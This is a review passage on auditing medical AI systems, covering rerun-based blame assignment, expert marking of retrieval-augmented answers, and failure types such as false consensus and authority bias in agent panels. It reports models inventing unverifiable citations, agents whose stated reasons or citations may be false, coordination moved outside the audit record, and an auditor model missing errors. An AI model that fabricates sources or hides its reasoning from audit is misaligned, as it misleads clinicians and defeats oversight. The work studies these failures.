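If a system gives different answers to the same question, one successful rerun with a corrected step is weak evidence that the step caused the failure. Suppose a diagnostic system gets a certain case right in half of its runs. After a failure, the auditor corrects step 6, continues from there and gets the right diagnosis. That would have happened half the time without the correction. The auditor should continue from step 6 perhaps 20 times with the correction and 20 times without it. If 19 corrected runs and 11 uncorrected runs succeed, step 6 very probably mattered. If the figures are 13 and 11, the difference could easily be due to chance.

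Repeating runs takes a lot of computation. FAMAS used about 430,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) for each Magentic-One log, about eight times as many as CHIEF. It was also by far the most accurate at finding the faulty step in those logs, at 41.4%, though it was given the correct answer. Repeated runs may not recreate the original conditions for systems that search the web or consult a live database, because the pages or records may have changed.

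An agent's stated reason may not be the real one, as with a language model's explanations and citations, but a rerun can test it. Several of these methods otherwise rely on agents' own accounts. CHIEF uses an agent's written thoughts to decide whether a planner tried to change its approach. In Audita, every message cites the messages it responds to, and Du and Chen treat each citation as an admission that the cited message caused the new one. Audita's reruns guard against false citations, because it does not report a message as a cause if the failure is just as likely without it. The reruns cannot test messages that are missing from the record. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of the coordination between agents outside the record, their audit missed part of the responsibility but did not blame any agent wrongly.

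Some causes never appear in the agents' messages. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners and found that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. If a medical assistant recommends an outdated dose because its search index has not been refreshed for a month, a trace of the agents' conversation may show only that the model used the passage it received. To find the cause, the auditor also needs to know when the index was last refreshed.

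### Cases without an answer key

A doctor who uses a recommendation system on a new patient has no correct answer against which to check each stage's output. The outcome may take months to appear, and it shows only what happened under the treatment the patient received. Barrak acknowledges that the blame flags depend on known answers and suggests substitutes for live use, such as checking whether repeated runs give the same answer or adding an agent that verifies the result. Neither is reliable when all the models make the same mistake.

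In the table above, CHIEF's accuracy for the step on the generated teams fell only from 52.0% to 45.6% without a correct answer, but all of these tests started from runs that had already failed. In a clinic, the auditor first has to find out whether there was an error. Patients can get worse after a sound recommendation, and a method that always identifies a faulty component will then wrongly identify one that worked properly. Du and Chen tested this with 300 simulated accidents that nobody had caused. Audita assigned no blame in any of them, while language-model judges assigned blame every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none".

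Registered duties are better suited to live cases, because an auditor can check them without knowing the right diagnosis. A hospital could require the dose calculator to use the patient's most recent kidney test, and the trace would show whether it did. Du and Chen prove that if components that follow all their duties can still make mistakes, no standard based only on the record can catch every harmful error without also blaming some components that followed the rules. To avoid both problems, the auditor would have to judge whether the answer was right, which in medicine means working out the diagnosis or treatment again.

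## Expert marking of each stage in medical question answering

Clinicians can work out the correct answer for a sample of questions and also mark the steps that led to the system's answer. In a RAG system, they read the passages the search returned, check which ones the answer cites, and mark the answer. This takes a lot of expert time, and few studies do it. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of RAG in health care. Only 47 (29.9%) tested the search separately, and 22 (14%) checked in fine detail whether the evidence supported the answer.

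*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually large study of this kind, with 80,502 judgments by 18 medical experts on 200 questions. Half of the questions came from patients on an online consultation platform. The other half imitate the American medical licensing examination and include long case histories. Two language models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, answered every question with and without retrieval, which gave 800 answers. For answers with retrieval, a search model called MedCPT supplied 16 passages per question from medical articles, guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia. The researchers chose MedCPT because it was the most common search model in the 29 papers on medical retrieval-augmented generation they reviewed.

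### What the experts marked

Each question has a reference answer, divided into short statements. The experts used only the must-have statements, which a correct answer has to include. For example, in the answer to a question about which drugs a pregnant woman with ulcerative colitis must avoid, the warning about methotrexate is must-have, while the list of safer drugs is nice to have. The 200 questions had 1,925 must-have statements, an average of nearly ten each.

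At the first stage, the experts compared every passage with every must-have statement for its question, and counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one, even partly. They then traced each reference in the answer to the passages it came from. Finally, they marked every statement in the answer as true or false and checked which must-have statements the answer covered.

| Stage | Measure | Definition |
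|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Precision | Share of retrieved passages that are relevant |
| Retrieval | Miss rate | Share of questions with no relevant passage |
| Retrieval | Coverage | Share of must-have statements that at least one passage supports |
| Selection | Precision | Share of the retrieved passages cited in the answer that are relevant |
| Selection | Recall | Share of the relevant retrieved passages that the answer cites |
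| Answer | Factuality | Share of statements that are true, or share of answers with no false statement |
| Answer | Completeness | Share of must-have statements covered, or share of answers that cover them all |

One patient asked, "Is poison ivy contagious between people?" The search returned passages about Poison Ivy, a character in DC Comics, and about a 1992 film of the same name. These passages lower retrieval precision because they support no must-have statement about the plant. Llama-3.1 then described the fictional character. Citing these passages lowers selection precision, and the answer scores zero for completeness because it misses the medical question. Its factuality could still be high, since statements about a comic-book character can be true. The error originated in the search, but the language model could have corrected it, because the word "contagious" made the medical meaning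 clear.

In another case, the search found passages about the right drug. A patient asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time, and GPT-4o with retrieval answered 400 mg. Several retrieved studies had used 400 mg as the standard single dose, but in different clinical or experimental contexts. Kim and colleagues think GPT-4o probably took the safety claim from these studies.

### Where the evidence was lost

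Only 21.7% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage. Together, the 16 passages supported 32.8% of the must-have statements. The search did worse on exam cases than on patients' questions, with a precision of 15.3% against 28.1% and coverage of 25.6% against 40.0%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the long case histories, whose details can steer the search away from the main problem.

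The models then used the passages poorly. On average, about 3.5 of the 16 passages were relevant. GPT-4o cited 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per question, which gave it a selection precision of 41.2% and a recall of 48.6%. Llama-3.1 had a similar precision, 43.0%, but a recall of only 27.5%. Citing passages at random would give a precision of about 22%, so both models could distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones to some extent.

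Both models also cited sources that the search had not supplied. These made up 10.2% of GPT-4o's references and 37.8% of Llama-3.1's. Of these sources, the researchers could not find 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama-3.1's online. Nearly three in ten of Llama-3.1's references overall were therefore unverifiable, and many of these had invented titles or authors.

With retrieval, the share of answers containing no false statement fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama-3.1. The share of individual statements that were true fell by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama-3.1. Coverage of must-have statements fell by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 5.4 for Llama-3.1.

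The six-point drop for GPT-4o is a net loss of 12 answers out of 200. This loss would be significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test only if no more than about 30 answers changed between right and wrong, counting changes in both directions. More may well have changed, because the models generated their answers with some randomness and an average answer contained about 20 statements, any one of which could make it wrong. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that standard retrieval failed to help than that it did harm.

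For completeness, Kim and colleagues compared the same must-have statements with and without retrieval. The table shows the percentage that the answers covered.

| Evidence for the must-have statement | GPT-4o, without / with retrieval | Llama-3.1, without / with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage supports it, and the answer cites the passage | 68.2 / 71.7 | 50.5 / 56.9 |
| A retrieved passage supports it, but the answer doesn't cite the passage | 65.3 / 60.6 | 57.2 / 56.0 |
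| No retrieved passage supports it | 64.2 / 62.1 | 51.3 / 44.8 |

About two-thirds of the statements fall in the last row. There, Llama-3.1 with retrieval left out facts that it had included without retrieval, which suggests that the passages distracted it. The contrast between the first two rows is harder to interpret because an answer that mentions a fact is more likely to cite a passage for it. The first row would probably look better even if citing the passage had no effect.

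An accuracy score would have missed most of this. Retrieval changed GPT-4o's accuracy only from 71.1% to 70.5% on the full set of exam questions from which the 100 cases came. But more than half of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were irrelevant. 95.2% of the statements that cited irrelevant passages were true, so a doctor who checked those citations would find no support for claims that were usually correct.

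### Two repairs as a test of the diagnosis

If irrelevant passages and unsuitable queries were lowering answer quality, removing the passages and improving the queries should help. Kim and colleagues tested both changes on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with up to 500 questions from each.

The first repair, evidence filtering, uses a language model to decide whether each passage contains supporting evidence for the question. Training Llama-3.1 on 3,200 passages that the experts had marked raised its precision from 48.3% to 59.2% and its recall from 56.6% to 65.7%, but it still discarded about a third of the relevant passages.

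The second repair, query reformulation, has the language model answer the question step by step and then searches with that reasoning instead of the original question. This removes unimportant details from long case histories and adds medical terms to short questions. On one question set, it raised the share of passages that the trained filter classified as relevant from 13% to 32%.

The table gives Llama-3.1's accuracy with 16 passages, the number that the experts had marked.

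| Question set | No retrieval | Standard retrieval | Both repairs | Gain over standard retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2 | 66.0 | 76.2 | 10.2 |
| MMLU | 73.8 | 76.4 | 78.6 | 2.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0 | 58.3 | 62.8 | 4.5 |
| MedMCQA | 52.8 | 57.8 | 62.2 | 4.4 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 4.4 |

Kim and colleagues' main figures are larger, with gains of 12.0 points on MedMCQA and 8.2 on MedXpertQA, because they compare the best repaired version with no retrieval. On MedMCQA, that version used 32 passages. Standard retrieval with 32 passages gained 9.2 points, and the repairs added the other 2.8. For GPT-4o, both repairs together gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA compared with no retrieval, but nothing on the other three sets, where it already scored between 86% and 93%.

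These gains support the diagnosis, as does the lack of consistent improvement when MedCPT was replaced with two other search methods. Sultana and colleagues also got their best results by combining query rewriting with a reranker. But the tests measured only whether the final choice was correct. The rewritten query contains the model's first attempt at an answer, so the search may favour passages that agree with that answer, even if it is wrong. Experts would have to mark the repaired system's passages to find out whether its answers are better supported. An oracle substitution, which gives the models only the passages the experts had marked relevant, would test the filter more directly.

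### How far the experts agreed

For part of the material, two experts marked each item independently. Kim and colleagues report their agreement as Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

| Judgment | Items marked twice | α |
|---|---|---|
| Does this passage support this statement? | 1,280 | 0.757 |
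| Does this reference come from this passage? | 416 | 0.926 |
| Is this statement in the answer true? | 972 | 0.512 |
| Does the answer cover this must-have statement? | 328 | 0.742 |

Tracing a reference to its source mostly involves comparing titles and text, so high agreement is unsurprising. Agreement was lowest on whether a statement is true, even though the nine experts who judged this were hospital residents or fellows, while the nine who marked the passages and references were medical students or recent graduates.

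Suppose 8% of the statements are false. Two raters who each marked 8% of statements false at random would disagree on about 15% of them, so an α of 0.512 corresponds to disagreement on about 7% of the statements, not half. That is nearly the share of statements that are false, and several times the drop of 1.6 to 1.9 points that the study attributes to retrieval. Kim and colleagues reply that the same expert marked all four answers to a question, so a strict expert lowers the scores both with and without retrieval. This makes the comparison more reliable than the absolute scores if each expert was equally strict with all four answers.

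Language models also helped to set the marking standard. GPT-4o divided all the answers into statements and chose the must-have statements for the exam questions, although it was one of the two models under test. Krump, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models’ Responses to Clinical Questions*, compared eight commercial tools by a similar method. ChatGPT extracted a list of key concepts from the tools' own answers, and information scientists advised at each step. If all eight tools omit a fact, it can't count against any of them unless someone adds it to the list.

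Many studies give readers no way to judge such problems. Of the 94 studies with human raters in Zhao and colleagues' review, only 26 reported how well the raters agreed. The raters also may not be clinicians. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), which checks medical answers claim by claim, used graduate students with training in biomedical or health sciences.

### Right answers after failed searches

*RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) separates search errors from language-model errors without experts. It first checks automatically whether any retrieved passage contains the reference answer, by comparing words and sentence meanings. A second language model then scores how closely the answer follows the passages, from 0 to 1. The two results divide the answers into four groups, which the table shows for Llama-3.1-8B on 59 questions about American guidelines for preventive care, with three passages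 per question. The paper doesn't state the size of the last group, but it follows from the other three.

| | Answer follows the passages (0.7 or more) | Answer doesn't follow them (below 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| A passage contains the reference answer | Effective use: 29 (49.2%) | Information blindness: 5 (8.5%) |
| No passage contains it | Lucky guess: 20 (33.9%) | Correct rejection: 5 (8.5%) |

The system answered 42 questions correctly (71%), but the search found the answer for only 34 (57.6%), so at least 8 correct answers came after a failed search. Those answers could have come from the model's training data, since the model answered 35% of the questions correctly without any documents.

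Answering from memory is a risk even when the answer is correct, because the system will probably repeat the old advice if the guideline changes. A system that reads its documents can give the new advice as soon as someone updates them.

The 20 "lucky guesses" are less certain than those 8 answers, because the grouping doesn't check whether an answer is correct. "Effective use" and "lucky guess" together contain 49 answers, but only 42 answers in the whole test were correct, so at least 7 of the 49 must be wrong. Some of the 20 may also not be guesses, because the automatic check can miss a passage that supports the answer in different words. In that case, both the search and the language model worked properly. A clinician could settle this by reading the passages for those 20 questions.

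### Assigning each error to one stage

In *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) assigned each wrong answer a single cause. Their system stores about 350,000 pages of medical articles as images, which preserves tables and figures. A search selects 2,000 pages, and a language model reads summaries to narrow them to 100. A model that can process images then receives the 10 highest-ranked pages and the 20 highest-ranked summaries. It either answers or writes a new query, for up to three rounds.

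The system got 79.4% of the 1,273 MedQA questions right, which leaves about 260 errors. One rater divided them as follows:

- Retrieval miss, 35.9%: the search found no relevant page.
- Filter miss, 19.7%: the filter dropped a relevant page.
- Misreading, 29.5%: the model drew the wrong conclusion although a relevant page was available.
- Drift, 14.9%: a new query moved away from the topic.

On this count, more than half of the errors arose before the final model had read anything useful. But the boundaries between the categories are unclear. Chen and colleagues define a retrieval miss as having no relevant page among the final 100, which could also happen because the filter dropped the only relevant page. Their recall figures suggest that this matters. The first search found 89.4% of the relevant evidence, and 72.4% remained after filtering, so the filter lost more than the search missed.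 Yet the rater blamed the search for nearly twice as many errors as the filter. A relevant page ranked 60th would also count as available, even though the final model would never receive it.

A second rater could have shown how often such cases change the result. The relevance labels also came from a language model, and the first author checked only 100 of them. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to where to look first in this system.

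Chen and colleagues also examined 100 questions that the full system got right but a version using ordinary text passages got wrong. The decisive evidence was in a table in 39 of them, in a figure or diagram in 20, and in text whose layout mattered in 41. An expert who marks only extracted text may therefore miss an error made before the search, when software converted the pages to text.

### Larger and newer models

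GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B are no longer current models, so Kim and colleagues' error rates may not apply to systems in use today. Studies from 2026 examine some of the same issues with other models, but none is a full replication.

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, tested five models with freely available weights, the largest about nine times the size of Llama-3.1-8B, on ten sets of medical questions. Retrieval usually changed the scores by at most one or two points. Even the larger Llama-3.1-70B gained at most half a point on multiple-choice questions, from 86.4% to 86.9%. The main exception was a set of questions based on PubMed articles, where searching PubMed helped considerably. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the models use the evidence poorly. Their automatic scores can't establish this, however, because retrieval would help just as little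 if most of the passages were irrelevant, as Kim and colleagues' experts found.

Retrieval can help newer models when they lack the necessary knowledge. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tested models on rare cases outside the usual guidelines. The models struggled without retrieval, but the two best, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini, reached up to about 82% with it. The study also gave the models the correct case report and classified the remaining errors. This oracle substitution for the search isolates the errors that a language model makes even with the right evidence.

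Clinicians who rate only the final answers may prefer RAG. In *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization*, clinicians rated answers with retrieval higher for accuracy and overall quality than answers without it. Kim and colleagues used different models and questions, so the two results don't contradict each other. The ratings alone couldn't explain the failures, which the study traced partly to overly broad searches.

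### Causes, rare harms and patients

Expert marks can show that two errors occur together without showing that one caused the other. When Llama-3.1 cited a relevant passage, 93.8% of its statements were true, compared with 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. The irrelevant passages may have misled it, or difficult questions could have made both the search and the model fail. Only rerunning the model without the irrelevant passages could distinguish between these explanations.

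A sample of 200 questions is also too small to reliably find rare dangerous answers. If a system answers one question in 1,000 dangerously, there is an 82% chance that a random sample of this size will include none of those answers. Factuality doesn't measure danger either, because a false statement about a lethal dose counts the same as one about the year a drug was approved. Experts would also have to mark the severity of each error.

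The effect on patients depends on what doctors do with the answers, but only 17 of the 157 studies in Zhao and colleagues' review went beyond offline tests. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), which tested RAG with GPT-5 and four other models, reports a benefit and a danger in its title. An expert who marks passages and answers can't observe either effect, because nobody is using the answers to treat a patient.

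## Audits of medical agent panels

A panel of AI agents combines its opinions on a patient's case mostly through discussion. A doctor who sees every agent choose the same diagnosis may take this for several independent opinions. False consensus is agreement that the agents reach without checking the evidence independently, for example by repeating one agent's mistake. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) looked for it in six published panel designs using their audit framework, MedAgentAudit.

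The researchers tested each of six panel designs on 100 questions from each of six medical question sets. Three sets contain only text, and three contain questions about scans, X-rays or microscope images. Each panel ran with four language models in turn, with all its agents using the same model. This makes 6 × 6 × 4 × 100 = 14,400 cases. The researchers also gave every question to each model on its own.

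| Design | How the agents work | What decides | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | It answers alone | The model | 73.7% |
| ColaCare | Doctors with fixed roles review a joint summary | A decision-making agent | 74.3% |
| MAC | Agents without roles debate openly | A supervisor | 74.3% |
| MDAgents | A moderator sends harder questions to specialists or teams | A decision-making agent | 74.0% |
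| ReConcile | Agents without roles read one another's answers and revise their own | A vote weighted by confidence | 73.6% |
| MedAgents | Specialists chosen for the case review a joint summary | A decision-making agent | 73.3% |
| HealthcareAgent | Safety reviewers check one agent's analysis | A decision-making agent | 70.2% |

In the published results for all the question sets and models, the panels were on average no more accurate than a single model, although they need several times as many model calls. A panel scored higher than its own model working alone in 57 of 144 comparisons, the same in 17 and lower in 70. Most differences were only a few questions out of 100, which chance could explain. Two of the largest were on one set of radiology questions, where ReConcile raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 69 to 79 and HealthcareAgent lowered GLM-4.6V's from 82 to 68.

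### Ten types of failure

To study failures inside the panels, Zhu and colleagues collected 3,600 logs from questions outside the test. GPT-5.2 read 720 of them alongside the correct answers and described every failure it found. Two clinical experts then sorted these descriptions into ten types. To check the list, two experts independently marked further logs and found no other types of failure. Their agreement averaged 0.76 on Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance and uses the same scale as Krippendorff's α.

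For the main audit, Gemini 3 Flash read the record at fixed steps of each run and judged whether a particular type of failure had occurred. It sent nothing back to the panel, so the audit could not influence the answers.

| Phase | Failure | What counts | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | Unsupported observation | An agent reports something that contradicts the case or image | 16.63% |
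| | Neglected source | An agent answers without using the image or other required input | 4.59% |
| Discussion | Wrong specialty | The panel's roles do not fit the question | 22.71% |
| | Generic expertise | An agent's reply lacks the specialist knowledge of its role | 42.73% |
| | Repeated initial view | An agent restates an earlier view and adds or corrects nothing | 98.42% |
| | Unresolved conflict | Incompatible claims about the same fact remain | 9.33% |
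| Decision | Suppressed minority | A wrong majority answer overrides a correct minority answer | 5.11% |
| | Authority bias | The merger accepts a view because of the agent's role, without checking the case | 28.76% |
| | Neglected contradiction | The merger ignores incompatible reasoning behind the agents' views | 5.48% |
| | Self-contradiction | The judgment changes between rounds without new information | 18.53% |

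A case counts at most once for each type of failure, however often that failure occurs in it. Each percentage is based on fewer than the full 14,400 cases because some designs lack some steps. MDAgents, for example, sent about 80% of its questions to a single agent, so those questions had no discussion to audit. The percentages are out of 12,451 cases for unsupported observations, 9,815 for repeated views and 10,056 for suppressed minorities.

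The 5.11% figure for suppressed minorities is the share of all 10,056 cases in which panels overrode a correct minority view. In many of those cases no agent held such a view, so when one did appear, panels overrode it more than 5.11% of the time. If correct minority views had appeared in 1,000 cases, for example, the 514 recorded suppressions would mean that panels overrode about half of them.

### From a misread image to a unanimous answer

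In one case, a panel answered a question about a pathology image. The audited agent correctly chose A but mistook the specimen label for a "surgical clamp" and concluded that the image showed an operation. The other agents repeated this description and added to it. By the end, the whole panel agreed on B, which was wrong.

Barrak's flags are based only on answers, so they would miss the agent that misread the label and would record harm at a later step. MedAgentAudit places the failure earlier because it also checks the description behind the answer. However, its probes don't change anything in the run, so proving that the misreading caused the wrong answer would require rerunning the case repeatedly with a corrected description.

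Two further cases show why it's hard to write a rule for the merger. For a pelvic scan, two specialists still favoured A in the second round, but the merger chose B because the agent labelled "Radiology" did. Zhu and colleagues classify this as authority bias. For a brain scan, the merger suppressed a correct minority: a radiology agent reported enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, but the merger followed two other agents that reported them as normal. A rule to always follow the radiologist would have prevented the error in the brain scan but led to the same error in the pelvic scan.

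Matching answers can also hide a conflict. In another case, three specialists all chose E, so a vote count would have shown complete agreement, but they relied on incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The merger described the differences as a matter of terminology.

### A failure in nearly every case

All but 155 of the 9,815 audited cases (98%) had a repeated view, so this failure can't distinguish good runs from bad ones. If 73% of all the cases ended with the right answer, for example, the accuracy of those with a repeated view would be between 72.6% and 74.2%, depending on how many of the other 155 were right. Repetition is also harmless when the first answer was right and well supported.

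The rate per step is more informative. It was 86.89% overall, but only 41% for HealthcareAgent with GPT-5.2. Even there, the auditor found at least one repetition in 84% of cases, because every case had three reviews where one could occur. A developer could use the rate per step to compare designs, though a lower rate doesn't guarantee better answers. For example, HealthcareAgent had the lowest rate of the four designs in which all cases went through this check, but it was also the least accurate.

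The auditor found authority bias in 49.44% of MedAgents cases but in only 10.6% of HealthcareAgent cases, although MedAgents was more accurate. HealthcareAgent merges only once, which gives the bias fewer chances to appear. An auditor would have to compare the accuracy of flagged and unflagged runs with the same design, model and question set to find out whether authority bias predicts errors.

Zhu and colleagues also report that authority bias becomes more common as the discussion continues, affecting 35.30% of summaries in the first round, 63.23% in the second and 68.75% in the third. Neglected contradictions rose even more steeply, from 3.39% to 69.79%. But the published counts imply about 4,800 summaries in the first round, 310 in the second and 96 in the third. Most panels stopped once they agreed, so the later rounds contain mainly the disputed cases, where contradictions would be more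 common even if further discussion did no harm. Comparing the same 96 cases across all three rounds would show whether the increase comes from the discussion or from the change in cases.

### How many failures the auditor finds

Three clinicians checked each of 400 judgments by the auditor, and the majority decided whether it was correct. For every failure type, the sample contained 20 steps that the auditor had flagged and 20 that it had not. Across the whole sample, the clinicians upheld 152 of the 200 flags (76%) and found failures that the auditor had missed in 6 of the 200 unflagged steps (3%).

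The paper reports an average sensitivity of 0.965, meaning that the auditor found 96.5% of the true failures in the sample. This figure depends on having flagged half of the steps. If the auditor flags a share f of all steps, and the two pooled rates stay the same, then

sensitivity = 0.76f / (0.76f + 0.03(1 − f))

When f is 0.5, the result is 96%. If the auditor flags 50 of 1,000 steps, about 38 of those flags are right and 12 are false alarms. The 950 unflagged steps contain about 28 more failures, so the auditor finds 57% of the failures, and missed failures far outnumber false alarms. In the validation sample, by contrast, there are eight false alarms for every missed failure.

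The same calculation for individual types gives very different results:

| Failure | Share flagged | Flags confirmed, of 20 | Failures among 20 unflagged steps | Sensitivity in the sample | Estimated sensitivity in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported observation | 10.40% | 13 | 2 | 87% | 43% |
| Repeated initial view | 86.89% | 17 | 2 | 89% | 98% |
| Suppressed minority | 4.67% | 14 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
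| Authority bias | 28.76% | 13 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Neglected contradiction | 5.48% | 17 | 1 | 94% | 50% |

The estimates for authority bias and neglected contradictions are approximate because they use shares of cases, not steps. All the estimates are also sensitive to one or two judgments. Even the 100% figures are uncertain, because if 14% of unflagged steps contained a failure, a sample of 20 would still include none about 5% of the time. For suppressed minorities, a 14% rate would mean the auditor found only one failure in five.

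The published failure rates are therefore uncertain too. If only 13 in 20 flags for authority bias are right and the auditor misses none, the true rate is about 19% rather than 29%. For unsupported observations, the adjustment raises the rate from about 10% of steps to 16%. The clinicians agreed only moderately with each other on suppressed minorities, authority bias and neglected contradictions, with κ between 0.41 and 0.50.

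The auditor model, Gemini 3 Flash, was also one of the models under test, and it may miss errors that it would make itself. The results for the radiology dataset VQA-RAD are consistent with this. Across the five designs other than MDAgents, panels running on Gemini 3 Flash answered 76% of the questions correctly, and panels running on GLM-4.6V answered 74%. Yet the auditor found unsupported observations in 72 of 500 Gemini cases and 217 of 500 GLM cases. Alternatively, GLM may describe images in more detail and so make more mistakes that don't affect the answer. A second auditor model, or clinicians marking equal samples from both sets of panels, could show which explanation is right.

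### Changing only the chair

MedAgentAudit observes panels without altering them. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, tested the merger directly by changing the instructions to the agent that chairs the discussion and makes the decision. They simulated a spine surgery department with seven agents and gave it 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord. Every run used the same case reports and risk assessments from the agents, and only the instructions to the chair and its deputy changed.

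| Chair | Operate now | Surgery intended, now or later | All three runs agree | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No set style | 57% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 100% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 100% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 88% | 90% | 86% |

The chair's style mainly affected whether the patient would have surgery immediately or after more tests. It had a larger effect than the language model behind the chair and deputy. Changing the model moved the rate of immediate surgery by 3 to 20 points in a smaller test on ten cases. The autocratic and avoidant instructions included explicit rules, such as rejecting objections briskly. But when Bai and colleagues described only the chair's personality, the rate of immediate surgery was still 77.5% with the autocratic chair and 15% with the avoidant one.

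The autocratic and avoidant chairs rarely changed their decisions between runs, which makes them look more reliable. But the avoidant chair ordered more tests in 95% of all runs, and three independent decisions made at that rate would agree 0.95³ = 86% of the time. Its agreement in 90% of cases is therefore little evidence of how carefully it weighed each case. The chair with no set style repeated its decisions less often, but its agreement was further above chance.

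One patient was a 75-year-old man whose walking had deteriorated. He had a compressed spinal cord and signs of hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain that can also impair walking. The chair with no set style reached three different decisions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose neck surgery every time and never mentioned the hydrocephalus. His real doctors also operated on his neck first, but his walking kept getting worse, and he later needed a shunt to drain the fluid. In this case, disagreement between runs would have been a useful warning.

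Agreement can still be informative within a single system. Bai and colleagues cite a diagnostic agent for which consistency between runs was the strongest sign of a correct diagnosis. That finding comes from comparing cases under one set of instructions, whereas their experiment compares different instructions. Their experiment also has no correct answers to check against, because the published treatment was only one team's choice. "Bias" therefore means a shift away from the chair with no set style, which might also be wrong.

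The experiment also suggests that listing warnings for a merger may make it more likely to consider them. The program gave the chair a list of the neurologist's warnings that could change the decision. Every type of chair acted on most of the listed warnings, from 76% for the autocratic chair to 96% for the one with no set style. Of all the warnings, including those that appeared only in the transcript, the autocratic chair left 72% unaddressed and the chair with no set style left 50%. The list may have helped, but the warnings on it were also more important than the others. Leaving some of them off the list at random would show how much difference the list makes.

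### Voting, weighting and discussion

A simple majority vote would remove the chair's influence. It is also the most common way to settle a debate between agents, according to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), which puts it at 46.4%, compared with 5.2% for weighted votes. *Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to prefer a vote to a long discussion. In its model, agents update their beliefs by counting one another's answers. If aₜ is their average accuracy after round t, then

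expected aₜ₊₁ = aₜ

Further discussion may raise or lower accuracy in a particular case, but it does not change accuracy on average. The average results of Zhu and colleagues' panels fit this prediction. A majority vote, however, can be more accurate than the individual agents. If five agents each have a 60% chance of choosing the right one of two answers, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. Agents that share a model are unlikely to make independent errors, so a vote among them would probably improve accuracy less.

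Discussion can also erase the differences that a panel is supposed to contribute. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) compared mechanical averaging with discussion on decisions about running health services. Before the discussions, all 12 measures of the differences between the agents' roles were clearly positive. After a discussion based on numbers, three were still clearly positive and six had reversed. After a discussion based on arguments, one was still clearly positive and three had reversed. Averaging necessarily preserved all 12 because it moves the scores closer together without changing their order. These results don't show which method led to better decisions.

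Weighted voting is meant to give better-informed agents more influence. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a design in which agents stated their confidence. Weighting votes by confidence worked slightly better than an ordinary majority, but only after correcting for the models' general overconfidence. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) also account for differences in model quality and correlations between the models' answers. They report that their two methods consistently beat standard ones, including in one healthcare setting. Accounting for correlations helps avoid counting the same evidence twice, but only if the correlations remain similar in new cases.

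Designers disagree about whether an agent's role should affect its weight. *MeDxAgent* (2026) instructs its merger not to use a simple majority vote and to give one relevant specialist more weight than five irrelevant ones. That rule would have helped in the case of the enlarged ventricles. But an agent's role is only a line in its instructions, and Zhu and colleagues' auditor found replies that lacked the expected specialist knowledge in 42.73% of cases. Giving "radiologist" agents extra weight makes sense only if they read scans better than the other agents, which a developer can test.

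A model can also accept a wrong answer because of the professional title of its source. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 5.9% of the time when it came from a medical student and 16.7% when it came from a specialist. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar effect in a chain of clinical agents. Two agents rejected another agent's proposal to treat severe pneumonia with ciprofloxacin alone, citing local resistance and guidelines that recommend combination therapy. Once the experimenters introduced that agent as an authority, both deferred to it, despite a warning that authorities can be wrong.

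*Belief in Authority* (2026), which isn't about medicine, offers a different explanation for such results. It found that agents with authoritative roles tend to keep their positions while ordinary agents give way too easily. If so, hiding the role labels from the merger wouldn't be enough, because the other agents would already have changed their answers during the discussion.

A final vote can hide a correct diagnosis that one model would have reached without the others. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) describes a patient with a kidney disease that OpenAI's model ranked first when it worked without models from other companies. In a panel with Gemini and Claude, the group settled on a different disease by the second round, and the OpenAI agent switched to that diagnosis in the third, so a vote at that point would have been unanimous and wrong. The study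 also found that mixing companies' models often recovers rare diagnoses, so this case isn't an argument against mixed panels in general.

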